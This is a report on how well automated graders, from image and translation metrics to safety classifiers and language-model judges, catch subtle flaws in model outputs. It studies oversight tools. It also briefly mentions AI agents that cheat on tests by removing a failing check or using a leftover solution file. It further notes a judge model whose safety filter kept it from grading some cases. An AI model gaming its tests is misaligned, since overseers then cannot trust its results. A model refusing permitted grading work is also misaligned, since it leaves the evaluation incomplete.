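# How reliably automated graders detect subtle flaws in model outputs

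## What automated graders do, and what it means to miss a flaw

An automated grader is a program that scores or labels the output of an AI system in place of a person. Developers use graders to compare translation systems, to tune image compression, to decide whether a new chatbot beats the old one, and to check whether a model will help with something dangerous. *Best Practice* (2026) defines automated evaluation as scoring "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items". The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

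Evaluators use automated graders instead of people mostly to save labour. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Consensus* that they spent 200 person-hours labelling five language models' comments on 366 faulty student programs, and new models with more outputs to label arrive every few weeks. But the saving is only worthwhile if the grader notices what a careful person would. Researchers have known for years that scores on standard quality metrics change little in response to some small errors with serious consequences. It is still unclear whether the graders used in AI safety evaluation to find dangerous answers and misbehaving agents are similarly insensitive.

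### The kinds of grader

A full-reference metric compares an output with a known good version of it and returns a number for how close they are. A streaming service, for example, can use PSNR or SSIM to score a compressed film frame against the original. *Puzzle Similarity* (Hermann, Condor and Didyk, 2024) describes the classical image metrics as computing local differences between the two pictures and then pooling them into one score. Without the pooling, the result is a map of where the pictures differ. For text, the best-known full-reference metric is BLEU, which scores a machine translation by the words and short phrases it shares with a human translation.

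A no-reference metric uses only the output itself. For example, a phone app that warns that a photo is blurred has no sharp version to compare it with. Developers usually train such metrics on human quality ratings, and the metrics typically produce one number for the whole picture.

A trained classifier takes an output and returns a label from a fixed list, often with a probability. Spam filters are a familiar example. Classifiers are also used for safety, as with Llama Guard 3, which labels text "safe" or "unsafe".

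A test suite grades a program by running it on chosen inputs, comparing the results with the expected ones, and reporting a pass or fail for each test. Many programming courses mark homework this way. The suite misses any bug that its tests don't trigger.

The last kind of grader is the language-model judge, a language model instructed to score, label or compare outputs. A company might give a model a customer's question, its chatbot's reply and a rubric (the written criteria for a good reply), and get back a verdict with a short explanation. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) treat each combination of model and prompt as a separate judge. This makes sense because they found that the best prompt depends heavily on the model. According to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey by Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira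 (2026), language-model judges spread because BLEU and ROUGE, a similar metric for summaries, often track human opinion poorly on complex or creative tasks, while human raters are too expensive to use at scale.

The distinction between classifiers and judges is not sharp. Llama Guard 3 is a language model fine-tuned to give one of two fixed labels, and Biskupski and Kleber had to adapt their judge prompt to ask for exactly those labels.

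### Size and severity

If a medicine leaflet says "Do not take these tablets with alcohol", deleting "not" leaves six of the seven words in their original order. The sentence is still grammatical, but a patient who follows it would do something dangerous. Rewriting the original as "Avoid drinking while on this medicine" changes every word but keeps the advice the same.

A flaw needs two separate measurements, one of how much of the output it changes and one of how much it matters, which is its severity. A subtle flaw changes little of the output's surface but matters to what the output means or does. The missing "not" is a clear example. *It's not a Non-Issue* (2020), a study of negation in machine translation, likewise observes that dropping "never" or "n't" is the smallest possible change and probably ruins the translation.

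Scoring severity takes expert knowledge. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, asked professional translators to grade 148 sections of instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital, in four languages. The translators scored fluency, adequacy and meaning, and separately scored the expected effect of any error on care, from 1 (harms the patient) to 5 (no effect). In the scoring examples, a translation that turned "nasogastric tube", which carries food through the nose to the stomach, into "test tube" got a 1. A translation that dropped "on-call" from a line telling parents to call the on-call orthopaedic resident, but kept the phone number, got a 5. When the translators could not judge an error's clinical effect, two paediatricians rescored it.

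In the Spanish results, the machine translations were clearly less fluent than the professional ones (3.82 against 4.20 on a five-point scale) but did no measurable extra harm, with almost the same severity score (4.66 against 4.69). A subtle flaw is the opposite case, a harmful error in fluent prose. A grader that responds mainly to fluency will get both cases wrong.

Translation researchers call severe errors "critical errors". *How Small Can You Go?* (2025) gives hallucinations, mismatched names and negation flips as examples. The prompts in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) give a language-model judge similar categories, including wrong numbers and health risks that the translation adds or removes, and tell it to ignore style and punctuation. These instructions are meant to make the judge score errors by severity rather than size, but whether it follows them has to be tested.

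### Why agreement is the wrong number

To find out how good a grader is, researchers compare its labels with labels from people. If each output is either flawed or sound, and the grader either flags it or passes it, there are four possible results:

| | Flawed output | Sound output |
|---|---|---|
| Grader flags it | hit | false alarm |
| Grader passes it | miss | correct pass |

The detection rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of flawed outputs that the grader flags, or hits divided by hits plus misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the grader flags, and specificity is one minus that rate. Agreement is the share of all outputs on which the grader and the human give the same verdict. Prevalence is the share of outputs that are truly flawed, so it doesn't depend on the grader.

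Suppose two graders each check 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are flawed. One grader passes every output, and the other catches half of the flawed outputs but also flags 20 sound ones.

| | Passes everything | Catches half |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 0 | 10 |
| Misses | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | 20 |
| Correct passes | 980 | 960 |
| Agreement | 98% | 97% |
| Detection rate | 0% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 2% |
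| Specificity | 100% | 98% |

The grader that does nothing at all wins on agreement. The arithmetic behind this is short:

agreement = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

When 2% of outputs are flawed, catching every flaw instead of none raises agreement by only two percentage points. A slightly higher false-alarm rate cancels that gain. High agreement therefore does not show that a grader catches flaws, especially when flaws are rare.

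This happens with real judges too. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges tested at Meta on 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of which broke a safety policy. The data are proprietary, so outsiders can't check them. One judge matched the labels on 90% of responses but found only 47 of the violations, while the other matched on 85% and found 63. Choosing the judge with higher agreement therefore means missing more violations. The judge that found more also raised 133 false alarms, compared with 69 for the other. Someone has to decide whether finding 16 more violations justifies checking 64 more false alarms, and the agreement figures don't show that tradeoff.

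Jain and colleagues had 14 language models judge whether feedback on student programs was valid. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would still agree with the human experts about 91% of the time.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, used a judge that agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. That is slightly below the 91% at which another grader could miss three flaws in four, but this judge caught about 97% of the answers that the raters called incorrect. Its errors were nearly all false alarms, often on answers that were right but underspecified. False alarms made up 10.8% of all cases, and misses made up 0.9%. The tasks are too different to rank this judge against the earlier ones, and a wrong legal answer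 need not be subtly wrong.

The terms in these papers are easy to misread. Jain and colleagues and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) both call a valid output the "positive" case. They therefore use "sensitivity" for how well the judge recognises good work, and call the detection rate defined above "specificity" or "true negative rate". A judge can have a reported sensitivity of 96% and still catch almost no errors. Similarly, the "false negatives" in *Beyond Case Law* are what this report calls false alarms.

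The best-known number in the field also measures agreement. In the work that popularised language-model judges, strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks, as cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). That was good evidence that judges can stand in for people when the question is which of two answers people like better. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) points out that most later work also tests whether the judge ranks like a human, and seldom tests what the judge misses.

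### Safety graders and the labels behind them

In safety evaluation, graders mostly do two jobs. In the first, an evaluator sends a model dangerous requests, such as how to write a phishing email, and a classifier or judge labels each reply as harmful or not. In the second, a judge looks for misbehaviour in an AI agent's transcript, which records its messages, tool calls and results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using graders this way to catch agents that cheat on tests. An agent might remove a failing check or find a leftover solution file, and the cheat can be one line in a very long transcript.

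Both jobs involve flaws that are often rare, and in both a miss does more harm than it does in a film frame. There is some reason to hope safety graders do better than quality metrics. BLEU does not take meaning into account, whereas a language model can, at least in principle, detect that the "not" is missing from a sentence, and a rubric can specify which errors are serious. *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (2024) found that the common translation metrics cannot penalise an error in proportion to its severity, but the design of a language-model judge does not impose this limitation.

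Early results are mixed. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, reports that its judges matched human labels fairly consistently overall. But in one set-up, one of the judges, Fanar, missed about fourteen violations for every false alarm, while ChatGPT had more false alarms than misses. Fanar's ratio is not a detection rate, because it also depends on how many violations there were to miss. Fanar's safety filter also blocked it from judging some cases, disproportionately the bad ones.

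According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's labels as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as asking the question several ways. The International Network advises checking a judge against human labels on a representative sample. This is useful, but if 2% of outputs are flawed, a representative sample of 100 contains about two flawed ones, which is too few to reliably estimate the judge's detection rate.

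The human labels used to test graders can also be unreliable. Biskupski and Kleber tested their judges on 534 items, all labelled by a single annotator, so there is no way to see where a second person would have disagreed. More annotators help, but not always. *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* (2022) describes a headline about Britain's "medical drug supply", which a translation system rendered into German as something closer to "medical care". Three raters marked no accuracy error. A later rater, shown the specific words, agreed that information was missing, though of a kind that a reader could infer or do without.

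People also report flaws that aren't there. In one round of the review that Zhang and colleagues ran on a food-ordering agent, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a second step meant to refute them confirmed 85. For some material there may be no single right answer. Hermann and colleagues asked 22 people to mark the visible defects in computer-generated views of a scene, and took the fraction of people who marked each pixel as the truth for that pixel. Even the professional translations in the Seattle study, the natural "known good version" for a full-reference metric, had clinically significant errors in 7% of Spanish sections and 20% of Chinese sections.

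Errors in the labels can bias the measurement as well as add noise. A subtle flaw that both the raters and the grader overlook counts as a correct pass, and one that only the grader finds counts as a false alarm. Tired or hurried raters are most likely to overlook subtle flaws, so the figures are least reliable for the flaws this report covers. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deliberately adding a flaw to a sound output. They then know that the flaw is there, and where, even if no rater would have spotted it.

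## Why standard quality metrics give small errors little weight

Most standard quality metrics average many small differences between an output and a reference, so a subtle flaw has little effect on the score. For the simplest metrics, a few lines of arithmetic show how small that effect is.

### Averaging over a picture

The simplest full-reference image metric is the mean squared error, or MSE. An 8-bit greyscale picture is a grid of whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If x is the reference, y the output and N the number of pixels, then

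MSE = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, puts the same number on a logarithmic scale in decibels and turns it round so that higher is better:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

If a 1000×1000 picture is perfect except for one 20×20 patch where every pixel is wrong by 100 levels, each of the 400 wrong pixels adds 100² = 10,000 to the total squared error, which comes to 4 million. Dividing by a million pixels gives an MSE of 4 and a PSNR of about 42 dB. On a medical scan, a patch that size could hold a small tumour. If the whole perfect picture is instead brightened by 5 levels, a change that few viewers would notice, every pixel adds 25, so the MSE is 25 and the PSNR about 34 dB. The brightened picture therefore scores clearly worse on both metrics than the one with the ruined patch.

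Scored by itself, the patch would get about 8 dB, which is terrible. But it covers only 1/2,500 of the picture, and averaging in the rest, which is perfect, adds 34 dB. If a share f of the pixels is wrong by d levels and the rest are right, then MSE = f × d², so halving the area of a flaw halves its weight. Even a patch that flips from pure black to pure white only raises the MSE to 26, about the same as the faint brightening. If the original patch were in a 4000×4000 photo instead, the score would rise to 54 dB, although the flaw itself would be the same.

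SSIM, the structural similarity index, is meant to give a score closer to what people see. It compares two pictures in small windows, typically 11 pixels on a side, instead of pixel by pixel. For each window it compares the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern of light and dark, and combines them into a value that is 1 for identical windows. The final score is the average over all windows, which again dilutes small flaws. The 20×20 patch touches about 900 of roughly a million windows, so even if SSIM fell to zero in all of them, the whole picture would still score 0.999. A mid-grey picture brightened by 5 levels also scores about 0.999.

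LPIPS compares features instead of brightness, where the features are the internal activations of a neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs. It passes both pictures through the network, measures how far apart the activations are at each position, and averages over the positions, so a lower score means the pictures are more alike. The features carry more information about what a picture shows than raw pixels do, but a small region still has a small share of the average.

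### Invented anatomy in restored scans

Restoration models turn blurred, noisy or low-resolution pictures into clean ones, and generative models do this partly by inventing the missing detail. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) shows examples from brain scans and photographs of industrial parts in which PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all scored a restoration with invented content above a slightly blurred but accurate picture. These are a few chosen examples, so they show that the metrics can rank pictures wrongly but not how often this happens.

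To measure how often this happens, the researchers needed images whose invented regions were already known, but human labels proved unreliable. Two domain experts marked the invented regions in 50 images, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.30. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues put the accepted threshold at 0.60.

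HalluGen plants flaws using a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, a correction normally pulls the image towards agreement with the low-quality input scan. For one kind of flaw, HalluGen reverses that correction inside one to three small patches, so the result contradicts the scan. For the other kind, it keeps the correction but pushes the patches away from the true image, so the result is false but still fits the scan. Each patch is 16 to 24 pixels wide in a 256×256 image, less than 1% of the area. Inside the patches, the anatomy changes a lot. The overlap between the tissue types in the output and in the true image falls from 0.86 in ordinary reconstructions to 0.36.

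Kim and colleagues had 1,450 images of each kind, enough to test the metrics properly. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a metric scores a randomly chosen flawed image worse than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They also report miss and false-alarm rates at each metric's best decision threshold. The detection rate is 100% minus the miss rate. The last row of the table is a version of their own metric, SHAFE, which gives the worst patches extra weight.

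| | AUC, flaw contradicts the scan | AUC, flaw fits the scan | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 38% | 28% |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 1% | 0% |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 74% | 70% |
| SHAFE (MedSAM features) | 0.81 | 0.75 | 68% | 14% |

LPIPS has the highest detection rate in the table, but that rate is nearly useless because LPIPS flags images without flaws almost as often as flawed ones. All three metrics had the true image for comparison, so a missing reference doesn't explain their failure.

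In the same benchmark, MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that works at several scales, gets an AUC of 0.79 on flaws that contradict the scan and 0.21 on flaws that fit it. The second figure is suspect. An AUC of 0.21 would mean that MS-SSIM rates the falsified images as better about four times in five, but the effect size for the same comparison is only 0.16, which is hard to reconcile with such a lopsided result.

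Planted flaws may also differ from the ones that restoration models produce. To check, Kim and colleagues hand-labelled 300 outputs from three real restoration models. On these, PSNR reached an AUC of 0.58 and LPIPS 0.42. SHAFE ranged from 0.58 to 0.79 depending on which network supplied the features, so its weakest version did no better than PSNR. All of these numbers are somewhat uncertain because they depend on hand labels, and the experts agreed poorly earlier.

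### Leftover shadows and failed removals

*PROVE* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) examined how metrics score object removal, in which a photo-editing tool erases an object, such as a stranger in the background, and fills in what was behind it. If the tool erases the stranger but leaves the shadow, anyone can see the mistake, but the full-reference scores hardly drop because the shadow covers so few pixels.

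The usual workaround for missing reference images makes this problem worse. When a tool is supposed to remove a stranger from a photo, there is often no photo of the same scene without the stranger. Evaluators therefore compare the output with the original photo, but only outside the area the tool was supposed to change. A tool that fails to remove anything can then get a nearly perfect score because it left the rest of the photo unchanged.

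Li and colleagues had 20 people rank the results of four removal tools, and used Kendall's tau to compare those rankings with the metrics'. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree on half. Averaged over three test sets with references, tau was 0.25 for PSNR, 0.11 for SSIM and 0.12 for LPIPS. Without ties, a tau of 0.25 means that PSNR and the people put about 62% of pairs in the same order. On one of the three sets, made up of real photographs, LPIPS had a tau of −0.23, so choosing the tool with the better LPIPS matched people's preferences less often than choosing at random would.

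The same paper found that PSNR and SSIM often improve when a diffusion model takes fewer steps and produces a visibly worse, smoother result. To see why, suppose a hidden pixel is equally likely to be 50 or 150. A model that picks one of the two values is wrong by 100 half the time, so its average squared error is 5,000. A model that always answers 100 is never right, but its squared error is always 2,500. The second model scores better, even though a picture made of such averages is blurry.

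This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who describe PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS as biased towards sharpness, but both can be true. Blurring a correct picture changes every edge a little, while one invented structure changes a small area a lot, so the blurred picture can score worse on average. But if a model fills the whole frame with crisp texture that differs from the reference everywhere, the texture scores worse than the blur. In both cases the total squared difference decides the ranking, and correctness matters only as far as it affects that total.

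Video metrics also give small errors little weight. Two common metrics measure how steady a video is by comparing whole neighbouring frames. Li and colleagues deliberately damaged good removal results by dropping frames or swapping in frames from a distant moment. The scores barely changed, and some even rose as the damage increased.

### Scoring a picture without the original

No-reference metrics score a picture without comparing it to a single right answer. NIQE, an early example, measures a picture's distance from a statistical model fitted to undistorted photographs. MUSIQ is a neural network trained on pictures that people had rated for quality. CLIP-IQA uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to measure whether a picture fits a phrase like "good photo" better than its opposite.

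Each of these metrics captures what good pictures usually look like, but none has information about the particular scene. If a restoration model sharpens a blurred number plate and turns a 3 into a crisp 8, the result is still a good picture of a number plate. The wrong digit doesn't lower the score, which may even rise because the blurred original looked worse.

People have the same problem when they see only the output. Kim and colleagues mixed their falsified brain scans with ordinary reconstructions and asked two experts to tell them apart. The experts were right 50.5% of the time. Training a metric on human quality ratings can't make it detect flaws that the raters can't see.

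Developers can also raise the scores without improving the images. According to *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), MUSIQ, CLIP-IQA and the similar metric MANIQA reward fine detail even when it is clutter. A standard sharpening filter raises the scores, and the method used to shrink the image can raise them too. A team that makes its images look slightly unnatural may therefore score best.

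Two no-reference metrics made for object removal err in the opposite direction. ReMOVE and CFD measure how well the filled-in area matches its surroundings. When Li and colleagues blurred that area more and more, neither score went down, and at strong blur both were higher than for the unblurred version. CFD is also meant to detect invented objects, with mixed success. In one example, a correct removal revealed a bicycle behind a doll, but CFD counted the bicycle's seat as an invented object and gave the correct picture a worse score than the unedited photo with the doll still in it.

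### How well the scores track human ratings

Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *LL-Bench*, ran a much broader comparison, with 28,919 restored pictures across 16 restoration tasks. They recruited 52 people with backgrounds in photography or computer vision, who saw each degraded picture next to its restorations and ranked the restorations on criteria that included looks and fidelity to the original. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each metric and the human ratings for four of the tasks, and the average over all tasks for which the metric could be computed. A correlation of 1 means the metric and the human ratings put the pictures in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

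| | Low-light enhancement | Compression artefacts | Rain removal | Lens-flare removal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| SSIM | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.35 | −0.04 | 0.27 |
| LPIPS | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.57 | 0.76 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| MUSIQ | 0.52 | 0.80 | −0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The averages are poor, but the metrics do well on some tasks. PSNR measures errors in brightening dark photos well, because a tool that gets the brightness wrong gets it wrong across the whole image. MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA, which don't use a reference image, do well on blocky compression artefacts, because these spread across the frame and look unnatural. Lens flare, by contrast, usually affects only part of the image. Both no-reference metrics have negative correlations on rain removal, possibly because a sharp photo of a rainy street looks natural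 and leftover streaks may even count as fine detail, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

These figures measure correlation with overall quality, which reflects both obvious and subtle errors, so they aren't detection rates. A metric could reach 0.8 by separating terrible restorations from decent ones while missing every invented detail. Liu and colleagues asked their raters to label invented or altered content separately, and found it in about 4% of the outputs of conventional restoration models. For general-purpose image generators, the lowest rate was 7.9%, and the highest was nearly 13 times the average for conventional models. As people switch to these generators, the flaws that the metrics handle worst become more common.

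A newer benchmark suggests that quality metrics match human ratings less well on the outputs of diffusion models than on those of older models. *DISRQAD* (Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues, 2026) collected human ratings for 14,000 pictures that models had enlarged from low-resolution versions, and tested 51 metric configurations against them. The median Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.65 on the outputs of older, non-diffusion models and 0.27 on the outputs of diffusion models. PSNR fell from 0.63 to 0.26, MUSIQ from 0.61 to 0.27, and NIQE from 0.36 to about zero. PSNR's correlation with the ratings was also lower within individual models, at 0.50 to 0.63 for each of the four older models and 0.18 to 0.41 for each of the ten diffusion models, so pooling several models does not fully explain the drop.

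But the raters saw neither the low-resolution input nor the true image. They judged only how good a picture looked, so an attractive fabrication could get top marks. If PSNR gives that fabrication a low score, its correlation with the ratings falls, even though a doctor or a police analyst would want the fabrication penalized. Kukuzei and colleagues say that their benchmark measures appearance, not faithfulness. The low correlations show that the metrics are poor predictors of what viewers will like, but the tests with planted flaws are better evidence of how well the metrics detect flaws.

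### BLEU and the missing "not"

Text metrics have no pixels, but the standard one has a very similar problem. BLEU compares a machine translation with a human reference in four steps:

1. List every run of one, two, three and four neighbouring words in the machine translation.
2. For each length, compute the share of runs that also occur in the reference. A repeated run counts at most as often as it occurs there.
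3. Take the geometric mean of the four shares, which means multiplying them and taking the fourth root.
4. If the translation is shorter than the reference, multiply by a brevity penalty of exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the translation.

The result lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually multiply it by 100.

Suppose the reference is this 20-word warning: "Patients who have kidney disease should not take this medicine unless their doctor has checked recent blood tests and agreed." One system's output differs only in dropping the "not." Another writes "Patients who have kidney problems should not take this drug unless their doctor has reviewed recent blood tests and agreed."

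| | Missing "not" | Three synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Single words found in the reference | 19 of 19 | 17 of 20 |
| Runs of two | 17 of 18 | 13 of 19 |
| Runs of three | 15 of 17 | 9 of 18 |
| Runs of four | 13 of 16 | 5 of 17 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.95 | 1 |
| BLEU | 86 | 54 |

The dangerous translation gets a BLEU score of 86 and the safe one 54. Dropping a word leaves the other words in place and breaks only the few runs of words that spanned the gap. Each synonym breaks every run that contains it, up to ten in all, and three synonyms spread across the sentence do three times that damage. BLEU gives the same score whether the new word is "drug" or "poison", because neither matches.

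The missing "not" barely changes the score for a whole test set. Developers normally pool the counts from all sentences before computing BLEU. If 100 sentences of this length were perfect apart from that one omission, the score would be about 99.9 instead of 100, a difference developers would probably ignore.

### Trained translation metrics

COMET, released in 2020, replaced word matching with a trained model. It uses a multilingual language model to turn the source sentence, the machine translation and a human reference translation into lists of numbers, then predicts the score a human would give. Synonyms cause far fewer problems for COMET because words with similar meanings get similar numbers.

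That same property can hide a wrong number or name. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) generated many candidate translations of each sentence and used COMET to select the one that scored best against the others. The selected translations contained wrong numbers and names too often, and COMET's scores changed only slightly when the researchers deliberately altered a number or name. Extra training on artificial errors of this type reduced the problem but didn't remove it. COMET averages over the words of a sentence to compute its score, so dilution is probably part of the reason here too. "Arrives at 17:00" and "arrives at 19:00" are also very similar sentences by most measures, even though the difference matters to a traveler.

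Those are old versions of COMET, and newer metrics do better on such tests. *xCOMET* (Guerreiro et al., 2023) presents a successor that marks the wrong words in a translation, labels each error as minor, major or critical, and gives an overall score. In the paper's own stress tests, it caught most local critical errors and hallucinations. This is compatible with the finding in *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* that the common metrics don't penalise errors by severity. Training a metric to find and label individual errors does more to help it pick out a changed number than training it only to predict an overall score.

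### Three causes, and what happens when researchers remove one

Three factors could explain these failures. The metrics average over the whole output. They measure distance in units that have little to do with meaning, such as brightness levels or matching words. They also don't account for what the output should contain. Some of the experiments change only one of these factors, which gives a rough idea of how much each contributes.

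The object-removal study has the clearest test of averaging. Li and colleagues recomputed the three standard metrics using only the area that the tool was supposed to fill in. The correlation with human rankings (tau) rose from 0.12 to 0.52 for LPIPS and from 0.11 to 0.43 for SSIM. The features and formulas stayed the same, so nearly all of the gain must come from leaving out the untouched background. When the researchers used only the background, all three metrics correlated negatively with the human rankings.

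PSNR rose only from 0.25 to 0.29 under the same treatment. Even undiluted, it still measured brightness, and two good ways of filling in a patch of grass can differ at every pixel. This suggests that the problem lies in the units PSNR compares. Li and colleagues' own metric, RC-S, also shows the effect of units. It needs no reference and compares the features of the filled-in area with those of the surrounding background, one small window at a time. With features from DINOv2, a vision model trained without human labels, it reached a tau of 0.59 over six test sets. It reached 0.44 with features from SAM, a model built to trace the outlines of objects, and 0.48 with DINOv2 but without the small windows.

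On the three test sets where both metrics can be computed, RC-S averages 0.54, barely ahead of LPIPS at 0.52. Their overall averages aren't directly comparable because they cover different sets. For object removal, most of the benefit seems to come from measuring in the right place. RC-S is still more practical because it also works on the other three sets, which have no reference.

Missing knowledge is harder to fix, since someone has to supply it. Kim and colleagues trained a small network on their falsified brain scans to detect invented details using the restored image and the low-quality scan, without the true image. It reached an AUC of 0.91 for flaws that contradict the scan, 0.77 for flaws that fit it, and 0.73 on real restorations. The network can catch a contradiction by comparing the restored image with the scan, but for a flaw that fits the scan, it must rely on what brains normally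 look like. It could therefore mistake a patient's unusual anatomy for a flaw.

A reference supplies only some of that knowledge. Object removal and translation both have many right answers, and the reference is only one of them. A reference also contains no information about which of its parts matter. For example, the human translation doesn't mark "not" as the word that the patient's safety depends on.

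### What averages are good for

It's a little unfair to judge these metrics by how well they catch rare errors, because they weren't designed for that. A company comparing two ways of compressing film wants to know which loses less picture quality over thousands of frames. An average is the right tool for this because the random ups and downs of single frames cancel out, and a flaw in one frame should count only as much as that frame.

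Yu and colleagues want human judgement at the centre of evaluation, but they acknowledge that metrics are useful. Metrics make results reproducible and comparable across papers and years. Developers need them to train models, choose between versions, and test many small changes quickly. Human ratings cost money and vary between people, and even for one person over time. Yu and colleagues also accept that fidelity to measurements often matters more than appearance in fields like medical imaging.

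They object that researchers use the metrics far outside that role. Nearly all of the restoration papers from 2014 to 2025 that they surveyed report PSNR and SSIM, although the field widely regards both as insufficient. Reviewers expect better numbers, so developers optimise for them.

The argument about averages holds for comparing systems that make similar kinds of errors, but it doesn't justify using a good average as evidence that an output is free of serious flaws. A restoration model can score half a decibel higher than another on average and still add a false tumour to one scan in a thousand.

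### Maps of local error

One remedy is to keep the map of local differences instead of averaging it. On such a map, the 20×20 patch from the first example would stand out as a bright square. Hermann and colleagues describe a family of "visibility metrics" that work this way, which graphics developers use to find badly rendered areas. Many include a model of human eyesight and estimate how likely a viewer is to notice each difference. That estimate is useful for a film, but a flaw that is hard to see can still be serious.

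If developers need a single number, they can combine the map in a way that favours the worst spots. Kim and colleagues do this in SHAFE. It splits the image into patches, computes a distance δᵢ between the features of each patch and the true one, and weights the patches by

wᵢ = exp(δᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(δⱼ/τ)

where τ here is a setting that controls how strongly the worst patches dominate. Suppose an image has 100 patches, of which 99 have a distance of 0.05 and one has a distance of 0.5. The plain average is 0.0545, hardly different from the 0.05 of an image without the bad patch. With τ = 0.1, the bad patch gets 48% of the weight instead of 1%, and the score is 0.26. A smaller τ would bring the score closer to that of the worst patch alone.

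The weighting also magnifies harmless local differences, which can cause false alarms. In the test on planted flaws, the three versions of SHAFE missed 27% to 32% of the flawed images and flagged 14% to 26% of the sound ones. SHAFE did far better than the standard metrics, but it is still too unreliable for a hospital to use alone.

Hermann and colleagues developed Puzzle Similarity, a metric that maps likely defects in an image when no exact reference exists but related pictures do. They apply it to 3D reconstruction, where a program builds a scene from photographs and then shows it from new angles. For each small patch of the new view, the metric searches all the photographs for the patch with the most similar features. A patch with no good match is probably an artefact. On 36 views of 12 scenes, the resulting maps matched the defects that people had marked better than those of any competing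 metric, including ones that had the true view to compare with.

Those people marked what looked wrong without seeing the true view, though, so the test leaves out flaws that look right. Puzzle Similarity also doesn't account for where in a photograph a matching piece came from. This makes it robust to camera movement, but a wrong arrangement of correct pieces can go undetected. If the program put a real window from the scene on the wrong wall, every patch inside the window would still have a good match, and only the patches along its edge might reveal the error.

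## Where a language-model judge can lose a flaw

PSNR and BLEU are formulas, so anyone can calculate in advance how little a small flaw will change the score, which nobody can do for a language-model judge. A flaw can be lost at any point between the output the judge reads and the decision based on its verdict.

Zhang and colleagues describe a test conversation with their food-ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. The customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would check the cart for dairy first. If the agent places the order without checking, five things have to go right before a judge can stop that version of the agent from being released.

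| Step | How the flaw drops out | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The judge gets the evidence | The judge sees the last reply but not the cart | The judge flags the flaw once someone adds the cart |
| 2. The judge notices the flaw | The judge has the cart but doesn't compare it with the allergy | The explanation never mentions the problem, although the evidence was there |
| 3. The rubric has a category for it | The rubric covers tone but not safety | The judge describes the flaw under an unrelated heading |
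| 4. The score reflects it | The judge mentions the dairy and still gives 9 out of 10 | The explanation names the flaw, but the score is as high as for a sound reply |
| 5. The score triggers a decision | No rule connects the score to the release | The logs contain a failing score, but the release went ahead |

The share of flaws the system catches is the product of the five steps' rates, where each rate is the fraction a step keeps of the flaws that reach it. If every step keeps 90%, the system catches 59% (0.9⁵), and if any step keeps none, the system catches none.

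### A gate that ignored the judge

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how many real defects their company's automatic checks caught. A program generated conversations of five to nine customer turns, in English and Mandarin. A language-model judge graded each conversation pass or fail on three criteria: intent (whether the agent understood the request), brand voice and personalization. It could also note a suspected bug. A separate gate gave the verdict that could block a release.

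A gate can pass a conversation even when the judge has noted a bug in it. In one batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the gate flagged none of the conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote bug notes on 125, and none of those 125 failed the gate. A keyword search classified 114 of the notes as describing problems with order confirmation or the cart, but the judge had filed 113 of those under brand voice.

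The notes could not have changed the gate's results. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and it never used the quality scores. In an older set of 381 conversations, it failed 121, all because the agent hadn't responded. Even a perfect judge would have made no difference to the gate, so the 0% measures the system the company built around the model and is almost no evidence of what the model can detect.

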